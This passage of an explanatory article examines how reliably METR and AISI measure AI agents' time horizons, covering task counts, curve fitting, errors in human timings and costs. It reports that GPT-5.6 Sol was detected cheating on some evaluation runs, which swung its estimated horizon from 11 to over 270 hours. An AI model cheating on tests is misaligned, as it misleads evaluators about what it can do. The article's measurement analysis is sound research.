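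Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, even with the limit. The longest takes 12 hours, so AISI's data contain no task length at which the model's success clearly starts to fall, and the upper end of the margin of error for its horizon estimate is very high. Two larger AISI tests simulate attacks on company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, so its reliability drops on more demanding work. AISI leaves both tests out of its horizon estimates because two tasks are too few to show how steeply success falls.

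## Too few long tasks to tell the curves apart

METR's suite, like AISI's, has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 66 are SWAA questions that take seconds, 157 are HCAST tasks and five are RE-Bench problems. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, five take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR has measured human times for five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. TH1.0 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, but six of them had measured times.

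With the extra tasks in TH1.1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its T50 to 2.3 times. But the logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree around T50, and only tasks many times longer or shorter than that could tell them apart.

### How many tasks a test would need

For the example agent, with a T50 of one hour and a T80 of 15 minutes, the logistic curve predicts 11 percent success on eight-hour tasks and the matching Weibull curve predicts 2.2 percent. Suppose a researcher runs the agent once on each of 37 independent eight-hour tasks and chooses the logistic curve if the agent solves at least three, and the Weibull curve otherwise. The researcher will choose the wrong curve 5 percent of the time if the Weibull curve is right and 21 percent of the time if the logistic curve is right. With 80 tasks and a threshold of five successes, both error rates are below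 5 percent.

The number of tasks needed depends on their length. The last column gives roughly how many would keep both error rates at about 5 percent.

| Task length | Logistic | Weibull | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × T50 | 33% | 29% | 1,500 |
| 4 × T50 | 20% | 12% | 200 |
| 8 × T50 | 11% | 2.2% | 80 |
| 16 × T50 | 5.9% | 0.12% | 50 |
| 40 × T50 | 2.4% | almost 0 | 120 |

A single success on a task 40 times as long as T50 would practically rule out the Weibull curve. But even an agent that follows the logistic curve would rarely succeed at that length, so a researcher would need about 120 such tasks to be reasonably confident of seeing one success.

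If all 31 of METR's long tasks took exactly eight hours and were independent, a test on the example agent would pick the wrong curve about one time in seven, whichever curve was right. That agent resembles the best models of early 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 has a T50 of 12 hours, so a task eight times that long would take 96 hours, more than three times as long as the longest task in the suite. On 30-hour tasks, METR's logistic and Weibull curves for Opus 4.6 predict 37 and 32 percent success, and telling those rates apart would require more than 1,300 tasks.

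Researchers could test the curve's tail on older, weaker agents, whose T50 lies well below the longest tasks. To apply the results to current agents, they would have to assume that the curve has kept its shape as horizons grew.

### The short end

Very short tasks are easier to make, but telling the curves apart with them takes far more tasks. On tasks of 3.6 seconds, a thousandth of T50, the example agent fails 0.10 percent of the time under the logistic curve and 0.24 percent under the Weibull. Because both rates are so low and differ by a factor of only 2.4, distinguishing them takes about 9,000 tasks. If all 66 SWAA questions took 3.6 seconds, the logistic curve would predict 0.07 failures in total and the Weibull 0.16. On 36-second tasks, the predicted failure rates are 1.0 and 1.6 percent, and distinguishing them takes about 4,000 tasks.

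Hamilton estimated that detecting a difference at failure rates near 0.01 percent would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. At that rate, an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks on average, so a smaller test might well record no failures. He also warned that short and long tasks differ in kind, so results for one may not hold for the other.

If one in 700 of the 3.6-second questions had a wrong answer key, an agent that followed the logistic curve would appear to fail about as often as one that followed the Weibull curve.

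### What a handful of tasks can change

In 2025, the T50 of the best models passed through the range from one to four hours, where TH1.0 has 14 tasks. The post *how to game the metr plot* argues that debates about AI progress relied far too much on these 14 tasks. Their topics are public, and many are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies already train for. A company could therefore raise its model's T50 by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. The author also reproduced the exponential trend from each model's overall score and a fixed slope, without looking at which tasks the model had solved, and suspected that the logistic formula was producing the trend.

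A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that many curves fit the data reasonably well and that the trend does not depend on the logistic. A quick fit with a different formula still gave exponential growth, though with huge error bars. The employee said the trend arises because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while the models' raw scores rise roughly linearly. Another commenter estimated horizons from local regressions, which use only tasks of similar length, and found a similar overall trend. The intervals were somewhat wider because this method, unlike a logistic fit, does not use results far from T50.

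The author largely accepted the point about the formula but thought the choice of topics was the bigger risk. One of the original paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons for caution. The METR employee's reply is convincing about the trend, but if many curves produce the same trend, the trend can't show which curve is right.

A commenter on the same post pointed out how small the underlying differences in score are. Opus 4.5 scored about 75 percent overall and had a horizon of 289 minutes on TH1.0, GPT-5 scored about 70 percent and had a horizon of 138 minutes, and o3 scored about 66 percent and had a horizon of 94 minutes. The five-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 is eight or nine of the 170 tasks. If every task counted equally, each additional task solved would lengthen the horizon by about 8 or 9 percent, but METR's weighting gives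 some tasks a larger effect.

In METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices, Barry refitted the curves without the 34 public tasks to check whether models had benefited from having seen them. For most models, T50 rose or fell by 5 to 10 percent, but for Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose five problems are all public. One involves training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, which Opus 4.5 had never done successfully and Opus 4.6 did in every run. On three others, success rates rose from 25–50 percent to 86–100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry therefore thinks the high scores are legitimate and that the drop shows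 how much a few tasks can affect the results.

### Errors in the human times

The curves also depend on uncertain task lengths. Barry measured the error in individual timings using tasks that several people had completed, and the error in estimates using tasks that METR had first estimated and people had later timed. About 80 percent of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging three successful timings would reduce the factor for timings from three to about 1.8.

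These errors tend to lengthen T50 for the strongest agents, because the tasks listed as longest include a disproportionate number whose length was overestimated. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that truly take eight hours and five that take 24, and METR mistakenly lists four of the eight-hour tasks at 24 hours. If an agent solves half of the true eight-hour tasks and a quarter of the true 24-hour ones, its success rate on the nine tasks listed at 24 hours will be 36 percent instead of 25. The fitted curve then falls too slowly for the longest tasks.

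T80 moves the other way. If METR lists an hour-long task as taking ten minutes, the agent's failures on it appear at a length where the curve predicts success, and the fit penalises such failures heavily. Listing a short task as a long one affects T80 less.

Barry's correction for these errors, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more noise to the times and extrapolates back to none. He multiplied the times by random factors, creating 200 artificial datasets at each of several noise levels, and refitted the curves. If λ is the variance of the added noise as a multiple of the variance already present, he assumed that

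T50(λ) = T50(0) · e^(bλ)

and estimated b from the artificial datasets. Setting λ to −1 then gives the horizon that error-free times would have produced. For Opus 4.6, the logistic T50 falls to 7 hours 38 minutes, which implies that doubling the noise variance lengthens T50 by about 57 percent. T80 rises by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes. With only the private tasks, the corrected T50 is 5 hours 20 minutes.

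The correction also brings the fits closer together. The T50s from three versions of the logistic and the Weibull ranged from 8.4 to 12 hours before the correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. Some of the apparent disagreement between curves may therefore come from noisy task lengths.

Barry warns against relying on these numbers. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's T50 rose by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent. For the strongest models, he can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. The method also extrapolates from noisier data to cleaner data that nobody has, and it failed for a local regression whose curve sometimes never crossed 50 percent. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changed T50.

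A cruder check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This shortened the T50 of recent models by 10 to 15 percent and had less effect on older ones. Some T50s stayed above eight hours, so greatly overestimated lengths for long tasks can't be the only reason they are that high. But with the cap, any T50 above eight hours is an extrapolation beyond the longest task.

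Random errors in the human times widen the confidence intervals by only 14 percent. Errors that all go in the same direction would have a larger effect. ErnestScribbler, who used AI to write most of the code, estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

Errors in the estimated task lengths also make it harder to tell the curves apart. Suppose the example agent attempts tasks estimated at eight hours, the estimates have the error Barry found, and the true lengths are equally likely to be longer or shorter than the estimates by any given factor. A few tasks will actually take an hour or two, and the agent will often solve those. Its expected success rate therefore rises from 2.2 to 9 percent under the Weibull curve and from 11 to 15 percent under the logistic. Even a researcher who knew the exact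 size of the errors would need almost 300 tasks to separate the curves, instead of 80. With two successful timings per task, the expected rates would be 4 percent under the Weibull and 12 percent under the logistic, and about 125 tasks would be enough.

### Results at the suite's ceiling

An estimate of T50 needs tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its ability. Its estimated T50 is 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human times for them are often guesses.

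The upper end of such an interval depends on very few results. Suppose an agent solves four of the five tasks that take 16 hours or more. If METR's bootstrap drew five of these tasks at random, with repeats allowed, all five draws would be solved tasks about a third of the time. Without a failure at the long end to pull the curve down, the fitted T50 could be far longer than any task in the suite.

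Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, has an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours on METR's tracker. The top of that range is almost twice the length of the longest task.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rules mattered even more than the choice of tasks. METR (2026) got three different estimates from the same set of runs, depending on how it treated runs where it detected cheating.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | T50 | 95% interval |
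|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes the model is not far beyond the best models of its time, but bases this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

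How to score cheating is disputed, and the choice affects the curve's shape as well as T50. If a model cheats mainly on long tasks, counting those runs as failures makes the curve steeper, and counting them as successes makes it flatter. Neither method measures how often the model would have succeeded without cheating.

### Longer tasks, more tasks or more runs

Timing people on more long tasks would help most, but it is expensive. About half of the human attempts in METR's original data succeeded, so getting two successful timings per task takes about four attempts. For 125 eight-hour tasks, that is roughly 4,000 hours if failed attempts last as long as successful ones. METR assumed $150 an hour for machine-learning work in a separate study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the timings would cost about $600,000, excluding the cost of writing and checking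 the tasks. The cost also grows in proportion to the horizon of the agent being tested.

Short tasks take little human time. One person could complete 9,000 tasks of 3.6 seconds each in nine hours. Most of the effort goes into writing thousands of questions that are varied enough to expose different weaknesses, with almost no faulty ones. METR also says that very short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

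More runs of existing tasks require no new human timings, but their value is limited because runs of the same task tend to agree. If the correlation between two runs is ρ, then m runs of one task contain as much information about average success as

m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent tasks with one run each. With a correlation of 0.5, six runs are worth 1.7 tasks, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two. Six runs on each of 47 tasks would therefore match one run on each of 80, if the human times were exact. Extra runs are more useful for studying how the hazard changes within a task, since Zhao's method depends on that agreement.

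An evaluation with METR's usual six runs per task takes at least one to two weeks, including restarts and checks for cheating. Long projects can also make each run expensive. In the study with the $150 rate, METR let models spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs while they tried to speed up the training of a small language model. At that limit, six runs on each of 47 tasks would cost $2.8 million per agent.

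Instead of using pass-or-fail tasks, that study compares how much a person and an agent must spend to achieve the same improvement. METR's term for the budget at which the two amounts are equal is "expenditure horizon." Estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Because a single project can use a budget of any size, this method doesn't run out of long tasks, but it doesn't produce a success curve.

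METR has been looking for longer tasks since at least the start of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that even the enlarged suite would need longer ones. In April, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed coding tasks that METR describes as weeks long, including the reimplementation of a 16,000-line codebase. Such tasks extend the range, but many tasks of one kind provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated projects.

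Some of the open-ended tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, such as designing new tests of AI systems, require judgement, according to Newsroom America. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks may reveal failures that automatically checked ones miss, but large numbers of runs are harder to score because people have to judge the results. The update also has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended interpreting horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

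The human times for the very long tasks in the update are again estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If that means a T50 of 40 hours, tasks eight times as long would take a person about two months. Timing people on 125 such tasks, with four attempts at each, would take 160,000 hours, or 80 years of full-time work.
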